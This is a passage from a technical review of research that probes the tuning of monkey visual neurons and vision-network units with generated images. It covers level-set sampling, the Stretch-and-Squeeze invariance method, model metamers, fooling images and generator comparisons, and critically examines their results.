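Noise could account for part of the trend in monkeys, even though Wang and Ponce smoothed the maps. It can break a contour into extra loops, and V1 had the noisiest maps. Even a perfect model could have explained only about 74 per cent of the variance in a V1 map, compared with 88 or 89 per cent in the later areas. Network units have no noise, so the trend in networks must have another cause.

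It need not be the number of peaks, however, because the loop index also depends on how wide a peak is. Wang measured width by fitting each map with a Kent function, the equivalent on a sphere of a two-dimensional bell curve. For a perfectly round peak, the part of the activation above the baseline falls with the angle δ from the peak as

e^(−κ(1 − cos δ)),

where a larger κ means a sharper peak. The fits explained a median of 92 per cent of the variance for units in VGG-16, an image classifier. In that network and six others, κ increased with depth. In monkeys, its average rose from 0.72 in V1 to 1.82 in V4 and 3.19 in the inferotemporal cortex. At 54 degrees from the peak, these values leave 74, 47 and 27 per cent of the response.

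The contours of a broad, off-centre peak soon reach the edge of the map and become open lines. For example, if a perfectly round peak is 20 degrees from the centre, its loop breaks at 39 per cent of the map's height range when κ is 0.72, but only at 11 per cent when κ is 3.19. The peaks in the monkey maps were off-centre on average. Sharper peaks could therefore produce part of the fall in the loop index even if the number of peaks stayed the same.

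The bell shape is also partly a result of the design. Any smooth landscape looks like a dome close enough to a peak, and the search had placed each map near one. Neurons that had not guided the search had maps more like ramps. Wang and Ponce tested this in their 2026 study by recording responses along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions from the end point of each BigGAN search on monkey neurons. When the search had strongly raised the firing rate, 52 per cent of the directions that affected the neuron gave bell-shaped curves and 12 per cent gave ramps. When the increase was weak, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent, so a ramp may mean only that the search stopped before reaching a peak.

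### Distance from a preferred image

Wang and Ponce interpret the bell-shaped maps in terms of radial basis functions, whose values depend only on distance from a fixed centre. On this account, a neuron's response indicates how far an image is from the preferred one, and the direction of the difference matters little.

Wang explored this idea with a simulated unit in DeePSiM's code space. The unit has a preferred code z₀, and its activation is

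f(z) = exp(−r² / 2σ²),

where r is the distance from z₀ measured along only n of the 4,096 directions. The landscape is practically flat in all the others. The unit thus has two properties that might change with depth: the number of tuned dimensions, n, and the width of the tuning in each, σ.

A map can't separate the two. Two codes of length R at an angle δ are R · √(2(1 − cos δ)) apart. If the directions are random, the tuned dimensions account for about n/4,096 of the squared distance. Substituting this into the formula gives the same round bell as before, with

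κ ≈ nR² / (4,096σ²).

The map therefore depends only on n/σ². A unit with 20 tuned dimensions and a width of 20 has about the same map as one with 80 tuned dimensions and a width of 40.

Further evidence comes from restricting the search to a random 50-dimensional slice of the code space. This leaves 50 numbers to adjust, which is enough to match ten preferred values but generally not 80. In the simulation, restricted searches did as well as full searches when n was 10 and fell behind as n grew. Wang made the same comparison on 100 units in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. The restricted search achieved a share of the full search's gain that fell steeply with depth, with a rank correlation of −0.893. In monkeys, the average share was 1.01 in V1, 0.84 in V4 and 0.71 in the inferotemporal cortex.

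These results suggest that deeper units depend on more dimensions. They don't determine n, because in the simulation a smaller width also increased the restricted search's disadvantage. The simulated unit also has only one peak, so it can't represent a landscape with several.

### Sampling beyond the map

The hemisphere covers only two directions out of thousands, so it can miss a neighbouring hill. It can also cut across a curved ridge twice, making the ridge look like two separate hills.

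For a wider view, Wang and Ponce sampled points from level sets in the full code space. They looked for codes that minimise

|f(G(z)) − c| + β · D(G(z), I*),

where I* is the optimised image and D is a perceptual distance between images within the unit's receptive field. The first term keeps the activation close to the chosen level c. With β = 5, the second term favours images close to I*, and with β = −5 it favours images far from it. The terms can trade off against each other. At β = −5, an extra 0.1 of distance compensates for missing the target activation by 0.5, so the samples need not lie exactly on the level set.

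Wang and Ponce used five types of search to find images at a target activation level. Three were local searches, which started from the peak and looked for the nearest images, the farthest images, or any images at that level (β = 0). The other two were global searches, which started from random codes and looked for the farthest images or any images at that level. They ran all five on 60 units in each of six layers of the robust ResNet50, at 11 activation levels with 40 repeats, for a total of 792,000 searches.

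The initial peak came from the usual gradient-free search, but neither the paper nor the dissertation names the algorithm used for the other searches. The paper mentions only "an optimization method". The sampling probably used gradients, because the paper's argument assumes that "a gradient-based search" can explore a connected level set, and because 792,000 black-box searches of 3,000 images each would need about 2.4 billion images. The results describe the units' landscapes, but they don't show that a black-box search could obtain the same samples from a neuron.

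### Whether the peaks are isolated

In every layer, global searches found images farther from I* than local searches did. The average distance was 1.53 and 1.62 times as large in two middle layers, and the ratio was greater in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets generally consist of separate pieces. They picture the peaks of middle-layer units as joined by "mountain ridges" and those of high-layer units as more isolated.

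This conclusion depends on the local search reaching the far end of its piece. Suppose a ridge runs 5 kilometres away from the starting point, bends back to within 2 kilometres of it, and then runs out to 9 kilometres. A walker who stays on the ridge and always tries to get farther from the starting point will stop at the first bend. A second walker who starts at a random place may reach the far end, 1.8 times as far from the original starting point, even though the ridge is unbroken.

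Ratios above 1 are therefore compatible with connected level sets, and the larger ratios in high layers could mean that local searches get stuck more easily there. The dips that Xiao and Kreiman found between pairs of optimised images, clearest in deep layers, also fit both explanations. A more demanding test would be to look for a path of constant activation between the local and global samples. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a suitable technique, which explores a classifier's high-confidence regions by moving at right angles to the local gradient. Small steps in these directions barely change the output, so the search can follow a level set.

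Even if the pieces are separate in DeePSiM's code space, a path through images that the generator can't produce might still connect them.

### Whether the peaks are round

To measure how round a peak is, Wang and Ponce divided the distance from I* to the farthest image in the local samples by the distance to the nearest. This ratio is 1 for a perfectly round peak. In middle layers it was large, so some changes to the image lowered the activation quickly while others hardly affected it. In the penultimate layer it averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.46 over 60 units. They describe this as surprisingly close to 1 and conclude that high-layer units resemble round radial basis functions near a peak, though not across the whole landscape.

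A ratio of 1.77 still means that the landscape curves downwards about three times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Close to any smooth peak, the ratio of curvatures is the square of the ratio of distances to a contour, and 1.77 squared is about 3.1. For example, on a hill with height 10 − x² − 4y², the contour at height 6 reaches x = 2 and y = 1, a ratio of 2, while the curvatures differ by a factor of 4.

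The true ratio may also be higher, because a local search that stops early underestimates the distance to the farthest image or overestimates the distance to the nearest one. Stopping early on the way outwards would make a peak look both rounder and more isolated than it is, which is the combination Wang and Ponce report for high layers.

The distance measure also has a limited range. Wang found that two random photographs are 0.56 apart on average. If the nearest image on a level set is 0.35 away and the farthest is as different as an unrelated photograph, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest is only 1.6.

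The simulated unit is another reason for caution. DeePSiM has several hundred directions that visibly change the image. If a unit is tuned to only a few dozen dimensions, many of the other directions will not affect its activation, and its level sets should extend far from the peak. The peak would be nearly round only if the unit responded to almost every visible change. The measured ratio is therefore hard to reconcile with the simulation unless high-layer units have very many tuned dimensions, the local searches stopped early, or the distance measure compressed the difference.

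### Changes without names

Every image on a level set gives the same activation, so the unit's response is invariant to movement along the set. This invariance is weaker than the kind Tsai and Cox measured along paths that kept the activation as high as possible. A loop around a peak at half its height shows only that the response falls by the same amount in several directions, and every smooth peak has such loops.

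Along some loops, the image changed in a way that is easy to describe. The responses of one neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex guided the search to a round, reddish-pink object. Along the contour at 80 per cent of the maximum response, the object kept its shape while its colour passed through the hues of the colour wheel. The same neuron responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, which is further evidence that it tolerates changes in colour.

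Most of the level sets that Wang and Ponce examined did not correspond to an easily named change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour. Wang and Ponce suggest that a unit combines several features, so more of one can make up for less of another. If the unit is tuned to d dimensions, they expect the level set around a peak to resemble a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere. With 20 tuned dimensions, the image at each point could change in 19 independent ways without changing the activation, and few of these would need to be changes that people can easily name.

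## Searching for different images that leave a unit's response unchanged

A two-dimensional tuning map shows few of the ways an image can change without lowering a unit's activation. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Lorenzo Tausani, Paolo Muratore and colleagues, June 2025, revised February 2026) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping a target unit's activation nearly the same.

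### Two objectives

The reference image x* is usually an optimised image from an XDream search of 500 rounds. Let f(x) be the target unit's activation for an image x, and let h(x) be the list of activations in some earlier layer. The experimenter chooses this layer, and can also choose the image itself, in which case h(x) is the list of pixel values. The program calculates two numbers for every candidate:

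distance = ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖

activation change = |f(x) − f(x*)|

The search looks for invariant images by maximizing their distance from the reference (the stretch) while minimizing the change in the unit's activation (the squeeze). An increase in activation also counts as a change.

The search uses CMA-ES to choose codes of 4,096 numbers, which a version of the DeePSiM generator that inverts AlexNet's seventh layer, fc7, turns into images. Each round tests 50 images, and a search runs for at most 500 rounds, or 25,000 images. It starts from random codes, whose images already look nothing like the reference but hardly activate the unit.

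Tausani and colleagues checked that the search needs both objectives. When they optimized only for the reference activation, the search found images that strongly activated the unit but were no farther from the reference than the random starting images. When they optimized only for distance, the images moved away from the reference, but the activation stayed close to its low starting value.

### Ranking images by two scores

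CMA-ES needs a single ranking of each batch, and two scores don't provide one. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Distance | Activation change |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 10 |
| C | 150 | 20 |

B lies farther from the reference than C and changes the activation less. Because B is better on both scores, it is said to dominate C in multi-objective optimisation. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A changes the activation less although B lies farther from the reference. A and B therefore form the first Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. C forms the next front once A and B are set aside.

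A simpler program could combine the scores into one number, distance − w × activation change. B would then rank first for any weight w below 20 and A for any weight above 20, while C would never rank first. Unlike Pareto ranking, this method requires the experimenter to decide in advance how much distance one unit of activation change is worth, and a poor choice would let one objective dominate the other.

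Candidates within a front are still tied. In searches for invariant images, Tausani and colleagues put the candidate with the smallest activation change first, so the order here is A, B, C. They chose this order because the searches had trouble reaching the target activation while also increasing the distance. Barring exact ties, no other candidate can dominate the one with the smallest activation change, so it always comes first in its batch. The ranking therefore favours preserving the activation, even though it has no explicit weight. CMA-ES updates its cloud from the top 30 per cent, or 15 of the 50 images. At the end, the program computes a front from all the images in the search and keeps one image for analysis.

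To find adversarial images, which are close to the reference image but change the unit's activation a great deal, the same method instead minimises the distance and maximises the activation change. C now dominates B, because it is closer to the reference and changes the activation more, and the first front consists of A and C. These searches start from the reference image's code, and the program orders the candidates within a front at random to encourage variety.

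### Results for 77 output units

Tausani and colleagues first measured distance in pixels and targeted 77 output units of a robust ResNet50, each of which detects one ImageNet category. They ran each kind of search ten times per unit. The table gives averages and standard deviations across units.

| Type of image | Distance from the reference | Drop in activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invariant | 271 ± 32 | 34 ± 11% |
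| Adversarial | 72 ± 12 | 111 ± 7% |

A drop of more than 100 per cent is possible because output units have no rectifier, so their activations can be negative. For example, an activation of 20 would fall to about −2.

The distances are Euclidean, calculated over all the pixel values in an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so pure black and pure white are √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. A distance of 271 is equivalent to changing every value by 0.70. Two photographs from the same ImageNet category are typically about 143 apart, equivalent to 0.37 per value. The invariant images are so far from the reference that many bright areas must have become dark, or dark areas bright.

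The adversarial images differ visibly from the originals, whereas adversarial perturbations are usually too small to see. Their distance from the originals is half that between two photographs of the same category, and 24 times the largest perturbation used in the network's training. The changes are this large partly because the search tried to silence the unit completely, which is harder than making the network choose the wrong category. The changes also looked meaningful instead of noisy. Tausani and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier work on robust networks, but a generator that rarely produces pixel noise would also favour such changes.

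For comparison, the researchers rotated, shifted and scaled the reference images. The invariant images were farther from the references in pixel distance than even the most extreme of these transformed versions, yet lowered the activation much less. This shows that an experimenter who tests only standard transformations can miss most of the changes a unit tolerates. The difference in distance is less informative, because a rotation or a shift mostly rearranges existing colour values, whereas the search could replace them. Reversing an image's brightness increases pixel distance far more than changing the position of its contents.

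### Whether a drop of one third counts as invariance

An image that activates a unit 34 per cent less than the reference is on a different level set, so the unit is not strictly invariant to the change. The drop is partly due to the rule for ending a search. The program stops once 90 per cent of a batch activates the unit at least as strongly as the top photograph, the one that activates it most among the 1.2 million in ImageNet's training set. Optimised images often activate the unit much more strongly than that photograph does. If the reference activates the unit 1.5 times as strongly as the top photograph, an image that only matches the photograph is 33 per cent below the reference, and the search may end there.

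In 489 of the 770 runs on the robust network, the program used all 500 rounds without meeting the condition, and the resulting images averaged 85 per cent of the best photograph's activation. The distance had levelled off by then, so more rounds would probably not have changed the images much.

Photographs are a more useful standard than the reference. Most of the invariant images activated their unit more strongly than 99.9 per cent of photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of similar size, so each contains about 0.1 per cent of the photographs. A "cup" unit therefore responds to these images at least about as strongly as it does to photographs of cups. The results support invariance in the sense that matters for classification, but they don't show that the activation stays constant.

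### Stretching pixels, middle layers and deep layers

The layer in which distance is measured determines which differences between images count as large. Tausani and colleagues repeated the searches with distance measured in a middle layer of 200,704 units and in a deep layer of 25,088. Increasing the distance in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast, and sometimes size. Increasing it in the middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, while increasing it in the deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

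A deep layer can change a lot without affecting the output when its features can replace one another. Suppose a "cup" unit adds two deep activations, one for a handle and one for a rim. Both are 4 for the reference, so the unit's response is 8. An image with a rim activation of 8 and a handle activation of 0 gives the same response, although it is 5.7 away from the reference in the deep layer. Stretching in that layer therefore makes the search swap such features.

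The descriptions of brightness, texture and viewpoint come from looking at the images. To test whether the three sets differ, Tausani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from an image which layer the search had stretched, using only the leading principal components of the pixel values. With a few tens of components, it was almost always right for a standard ResNet50 and right more than 80 per cent of the time for the robust one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The sets are distinct, but brightness alone might separate one of them from the others, so the classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that the other two differ in texture and viewpoint specifically.

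The number of independent ways the images vary also depended on the layer. For the robust network's "chickadee" unit, the researchers collected 500 invariant images per layer. Principal component analysis needed between 230 and 340 components to cover 95 per cent of the variance. A second method, which uses only each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave between 10 and 30 dimensions. The methods can disagree because a curved set needs more components than it has dimensions. A circle, for instance, needs two components, although one number is enough to locate a point on it. Both methods gave the lowest number for pixel stretching and the highest for middle-layer stretching.

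These estimates describe the images where searches on one unit ended, all of which were pushed towards the edge of the set that leaves the unit's response unchanged. The full set may have a different dimension. With only 500 points, the nearest-neighbour method may also give estimates that are too low.

The figure for pixels may be low because repeated searches head towards the same extreme image. In pixel space, the image farthest from the reference is made by changing every value darker than mid-grey to 1 and every brighter value to 0. Consistent with this explanation, images from different pixel searches were more alike in both networks than images from different middle-layer or deep-layer searches, relative to the distances between photographs.

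The method also works on hidden units, which have no predefined category. Tausani and colleagues targeted 50 units in each of the two hidden layers, changing the pixels as much as possible while preserving the unit's response. Whatever the unit ignores can change freely, so the parts that stay similar across searches show what it responds to. In the examples, these parts stood out more clearly than in ordinary optimised images, which often contain irrelevant detail.

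### What people and other networks recognise

If a network tolerates the same changes as people do, people should still recognise its invariant images. Tausani and colleagues tested this using ten reference photographs from each of 12 categories, including goldfish, candle and grand piano. For each photograph, they made six invariant images, one for each combination of network (a standard or a robust ResNet50) and stretched representation (the pixels, the middle layer or the deep layer). The test also included the original photographs and ordinary optimised images from both networks.

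Twenty-five people recruited online each classified 540 images. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond gap and then a burst of coloured noise. The participant then picked one of the 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3 per cent.

People recognised the robust network's optimised images about as well as photographs, and the standard network's much less well. They also recognised the robust network's invariant images more often than the standard network's. Recognition of the robust network's invariant images was best after pixel stretching and fell as the stretching moved to the middle layer and then the deep layer. The standard network showed the opposite trend, with recognition best after deep-layer stretching and no significant difference between pixel and middle-layer stretching.

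In the table of statistical tests, the comparison between the standard network's deep and middle layers has a minus sign, which would mean that the middle-layer images were easier. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the deep-layer images were clearly easier than the pixel images, which were about as easy as the middle-layer ones.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of six other network designs on the same test, each in a standard and a robust version.

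| Network searched | Layer stretched | Standard observers | Robust observers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Pixels | 39.7 | 22.4 |
| Standard | Middle | 47.6 | 25.6 |
| Standard | Deep | 77.9 | 63.6 |
| Robust | Pixels | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| Robust | Middle | 72.2 | 85.7 |
| Robust | Deep | 72.1 | 88.8 |

Tausani and colleagues emphasise that the robust network's advantage shrinks with depth, and conclude that this kind of training fails to make high-level invariances easier to interpret. The advantage also shrinks when the observers are networks, but mostly because scores for the standard network's images rise. For robust observers, the gap narrows by 46 percentage points, from 71 to 25. The standard network's gain accounts for 41 of those points and the robust network's loss for 5. The robust observers did slightly better on the robust network's deep-layer images than on its middle-layer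 ones. The evidence for a steady decline in the robust network therefore comes mainly from the human results.

Searches on two other networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, gave similar trends with network observers.

### Another kind of robustness, and another architecture

The robust networks in these tests had trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean (L2) length, with a limit of 3 for ResNet50. A different scheme, L∞, limits the change to each colour value, here to 4/255. The L2 limit allows a single colour value to change from 0 to 1, which the L∞ limit rules out. But changing all 150,528 values by 4/255, which L∞ allows, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1, twice the L2 limit.

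When Tausani and colleagues searched an L∞-robust ResNet50, recognition of its invariant images no longer declined with depth. Other L∞-robust networks recognised these images equally well or better as the stretched layer became deeper. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make deep invariances hard to recognise. But no people took this test, and the networks that recognised the images best had the same type of training as the searched network, which may have given them similar invariances.

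The researchers also searched two vision transformers. These networks cut the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in every layer, whereas a convolutional unit starts with a small neighbourhood. One transformer was trained to classify ImageNet images. The other came from CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and the researchers added a layer of category units to it. Observer networks had trouble recognising images made by stretching the pixels, but did better with those from the middle and deep layers. The middle-layer and deep-layer images looked much alike, which Tausani and colleagues connect to the view that transformers build features in a less strictly layered way.

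### Model metamers

The human test resembles an earlier one by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph throughout a layer. The name comes from colour vision, where two physically different lights are metamers if they look identical.

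To make a different image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer, Feather and colleagues start with white noise and use gradient descent to reduce the difference in activations. They accept the result only if its activations match the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and the network assigns the result and the original photograph to the same category. Later layers receive their input from the matched layer, so their activations match too. The pixels and the activations in earlier layers can still differ.

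Metamers from early layers look like the original photograph. Those from the late layers of standard networks often look like noise, and people asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than guessing. Networks trained without category labels gave much the same result. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. The late-layer metamers of every network were still harder to recognise than photographs.

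Most networks also failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of other standard networks. Across layers and models, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that matching the late layers of several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps, can produce recognisable images.

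A metamer keeps all of the chosen layer's activations fixed, so it shows which differences between images the network has discarded by that layer. Stretch-and-Squeeze instead changes those activations as much as possible while holding one later unit's response fixed, so it shows which differences affect the layer but not the unit. For the "cup" unit above, a metamer would keep the handle and rim activations at 4 each, while Stretch-and-Squeeze would move them toward 8 and 0.

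Tausani and colleagues made metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze images from the same 120 photographs. Observer networks recognised at least 98 per cent of the robust network's metamers on average, whichever layer the metamers matched. For the standard network's deep layer, standard observers recognised 31 per cent of the metamers and 78 per cent of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images. Robust observers recognised 12 per cent and 64 per cent, respectively.

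The difference in method may not fully explain that last contrast. Stretch-and-Squeeze draws every image with a generator that learned from photographs, while the metamer procedure can set each pixel freely. Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any such preference for natural-looking images because it could hide a network's odd invariances. When they added a preference for smooth images as a check, people recognised a standard network's metamers more often. A fair comparison would use the same generator for both kinds of image.

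The standard network's metamers also seem to have matched the photographs poorly in this comparison. In the deep layer, their average distance from their references was 357, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same category. For the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's deep-layer distances don't support Tausani and colleagues' description of all the metamers as far closer than photographs of the same category. The poor recognition of those images is therefore weak evidence about what the layer discards, although it agrees with the earlier results.

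### An earlier gradient-free search

Tsai and Cox traced invariance paths from activations alone in 2015. This contradicts the broad claim by Tausani and colleagues, in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, that Stretch-and-Squeeze is to the best of their knowledge the first gradient-free method to infer invariance systematically. Their paper does not cite the 2015 work.

Both methods explore the trade-off between distance and activation. Tsai and Cox fixed the distance in advance, while Stretch-and-Squeeze lets both vary and keeps the best compromises. Unlike the earlier method, it also works on large colour images in trained networks and can measure distance in any layer instead of only in pixels.

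Neither method has yet mapped the invariances of a real neuron. Stretching a hidden layer would require recordings from an earlier brain area, where experimenters can reach only a small fraction of the cells. Tausani and colleagues simulated this limit by measuring distance with 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen units of a layer, and found similar invariant images. A bigger obstacle is that a search may need 25,000 images, while a typical session allows only 3,000. Finding the reference image also requires a separate search.

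For now, fitted models are more practical. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) trained predictive models on large-scale recordings, used them to design dissimilar images that should excite the same neuron, and tested the images on live mice. It found that one part of the receptive field responds to a fine texture even when the texture shifts, while another part requires a coarse pattern in a fixed position.

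The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 accepted *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, but no other group appears to have published a test or critique of the method.

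## How the choice of image space changes what a search finds

Every search needs an encoding, a rule that turns the numbers it adjusts into a picture. The encoding determines which images the search can reach and which are only a small change apart. Those small changes matter because the search builds each batch from the last one. XDream mostly compared generators from one family, but other experiments have used encodings that differ far more, from independent pixels to English sentences.

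### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a classifier would assign to a class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures of each class, but most of the results were unrecognisable, and they called these "fooling images".

Their score was the classifier's confidence, which isn't the same as a unit's activation. A final step called softmax turns the activations a₁ to a_K of the K output units into confidences that add up to 1:

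p_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)).

If 999 of the 1,000 ImageNet units have an activation of 0, the remaining unit needs an activation of only 16.1 to reach 99.99 per cent confidence. Doubling that activation would add less than 0.01 of a percentage point. Confidence also rises when the activations of competing classes fall. An image with 99.99 per cent confidence may therefore produce an activation far below the unit's maximum.

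The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for every class. In each round it picks one of these images at random, mutates a copy and runs the copy through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. Suppose the stored images for cat, dog and bus have confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and a mutated copy of the cat image scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The copy replaces only the bus image. A search for cats alone would have discarded the copy. The method suits classifiers because a single test returns a score for every class. Fontaine and colleagues later combined MAP-Elites with CMA-ES.

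Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings. The first stores every pixel separately, which takes 784 numbers for a small greyscale digit and 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The images start as random noise, and each number has a 10 per cent chance of mutating.

The second encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates x and y. Its units apply simple functions such as Gaussians and sines, which give the picture symmetry and repetition. If x runs from −1 to 1, for example, the Gaussian e^(−x²) equals 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right. The function sin(10y) draws horizontal bands, and changing the 10 to 20 doubles their number. With independent pixels, the same change would take thousands of coordinated mutations. Evolution starts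 with networks that have no hidden units and adds units over time, so it tries simple patterns first.

The table gives the median confidence for AlexNet and for LeNet, a classifier that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LeNet | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
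| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On AlexNet, the pixel search reached 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, with images that resemble television static. The CPPN search reached that level for many classes, and its median confidence was similar to that for natural images.

Apart from rounding, every picture a CPPN draws is also a list of pixel values, so the pixel search could have represented all of the successful CPPN images. The gap in the table reflects how hard those images were to find. Gradient ascent on the pixels also reached 99.99 per cent, with images that looked different from those of either search.

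The mutation schedule probably made the pixel search harder. The mutation rate halved every 1,000 generations, so the average number of values changed in a copy fell from about 19,700 at the start to 19 after 10,000 generations and 0.6 after 15,000. In the last quarter of the run, many copies would have been identical to their parents. A different schedule might have narrowed the gap, though the pixel encoding does not favour regular patterns.

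### What the fooling images contain

Many CPPN images contain features of their class, such as red stitching on white for the baseball and a grid of buttons for the remote control. These features often recur many times in one picture, but repetition alone isn't evidence about the classifier, because CPPNs tend to repeat patterns whatever the score. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed some of the copies by hand, and in many images the network's confidence dropped slightly. They inferred that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, from tests that included object silhouettes.

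CPPNs can also draw recognisable objects. On the website PicBreeder, people evolved such pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the person had given the picture, so the encoding alone doesn't explain the unrecognisable results. The search selected images by AlexNet's confidence, and once a baseball's stitching was enough to make that confidence high, nothing in the selection favoured adding the rest of the ball.

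The search did worst on dogs and cats, which fill an unusually large number of ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that softmax may be the cause, because an image that activates the Japanese spaniel unit probably also activates the units for other spaniels, which lowers the confidence for Japanese spaniel. They also suggest that the network may have overfitted less to these animals because it was trained on so many images of them.

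Several networks share some of the features the search exploited. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different starting weights, 64 per cent of the images evolved on one received the same top label from the other. Only 6 per cent received at least 99 per cent confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the top labels matched for about a fifth of the images.

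Nguyen and colleagues then added the evolved images to the training set as an extra class and trained new networks. LeNet could still be fooled after 15 cycles of evolution and retraining. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, reduced the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the extra class. It had evidently learned to detect the style of CPPN pictures, so the result doesn't show that it would resist images from another encoding.

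Tausani and colleagues tested robust and standard networks with human viewers and showed that training can affect whether an optimised image is recognisable, even when the encoding stays the same.

### Two generators for the same neuron

One can study the effect of an image space more directly by searching two spaces for images that drive the same neuron. Wang and Ponce did this in 2026 with DeePSiM, which tends to produce textures and fragments, and BigGAN, which produces whole objects. Half of BigGAN's 256 input numbers control the object's category, and the other half control variations such as pose and size.

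Wang and Ponce measured how closely each generator's images resemble ImageNet photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections. Lower values mean greater similarity. BigGAN scored about 10 and DeePSiM 197, compared with about 416 for white noise. However, BigGAN rarely generates an image without an object in it, and when they used it to reconstruct a random photograph, it tended to produce an object whatever the photograph contained.

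Each experiment targeted one recording site in a monkey's brain, usually a small cluster of neurons. Two CMA-ES searches ran in parallel, one per generator, and the program interleaved their images. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, with a 150-millisecond gap before the next. Its score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Wang and Ponce kept 154 of 170 paired experiments, from two monkeys.

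A search counted as successful if two consecutive batches evoked significantly stronger responses than the first two. The table shows the number of successes in V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), and which generator's final images evoked the stronger response.

| Area | DeePSiM successes | BigGAN successes | Stronger final images |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DeePSiM |
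| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | DeePSiM |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No significant difference |

The success counts are slightly biased against BigGAN, because its first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSiM's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. Comparing final responses avoids this problem and gives the same pattern. In V1 and V4, the responses to DeePSiM's images matched those to BigGAN's within a few batches and then exceeded them. In PIT, the responses to BigGAN's images stayed higher throughout in more than 40 per cent of the experiments. When both searches succeeded in PIT, BigGAN needed 17.7 batches on average to achieve 80 per cent of the total increase, and DeePSiM needed 22.3.

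In earlier work, Rose and colleagues found that DeePSiM searches took longer to converge in late visual areas than in early ones, and longer in each layer of AlexNet than in the layer before. They attributed the slowdown to more specific tuning. However, Wang and Ponce found no slowdown between V4 and PIT when they searched BigGAN's space. Convergence time therefore depends on how well the image space suits the neuron, so it can't by itself measure the neuron's specificity.

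Which generator's images evoked stronger firing also changed over the course of a single response. In PIT, DeePSiM's images evoked stronger firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's images did from 110 milliseconds onwards. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average over time that guided the search. In V4, DeePSiM's images evoked stronger firing until about 110 milliseconds, after which the responses were similar.

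### The same test on network units

Wang and Ponce also ran the paired searches on units in convolutional networks, with ten searches per generator for each unit. DeePSiM reached higher activations in every layer, even the output layer. It also reached higher activations when gradient ascent replaced the evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, so its advantage doesn't depend on that algorithm.

In the robust ResNet50, the gap between DeePSiM and BigGAN was smaller in the last two layers tested than in earlier ones. DeePSiM also needed more batches to overtake BigGAN in deeper layers. The trend is therefore in the same direction as in the monkeys, but no network layer responded equally well to both generators, whereas PIT did.

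Wang and Ponce attribute the difference to such networks' known bias towards texture. They also note that most vision models lack the changing response over time that favoured BigGAN in PIT. DeePSiM's easily adjusted contrast may also contribute, because more contrast can keep raising a unit's activation, whereas a neuron's firing rate has a ceiling. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the generators differ in architecture, training and the features they learned. Wang and Ponce acknowledge this, but argue that a generator that was just easier to steer should have done better in every visual area, which DeePSiM did not.

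The two final images for one site often looked quite different. In one PIT experiment, the DeePSiM search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge, and the site responded about equally to both images. Wang and Ponce conclude from cases like this that many PIT neurons respond to local features that can occur in very different pictures.

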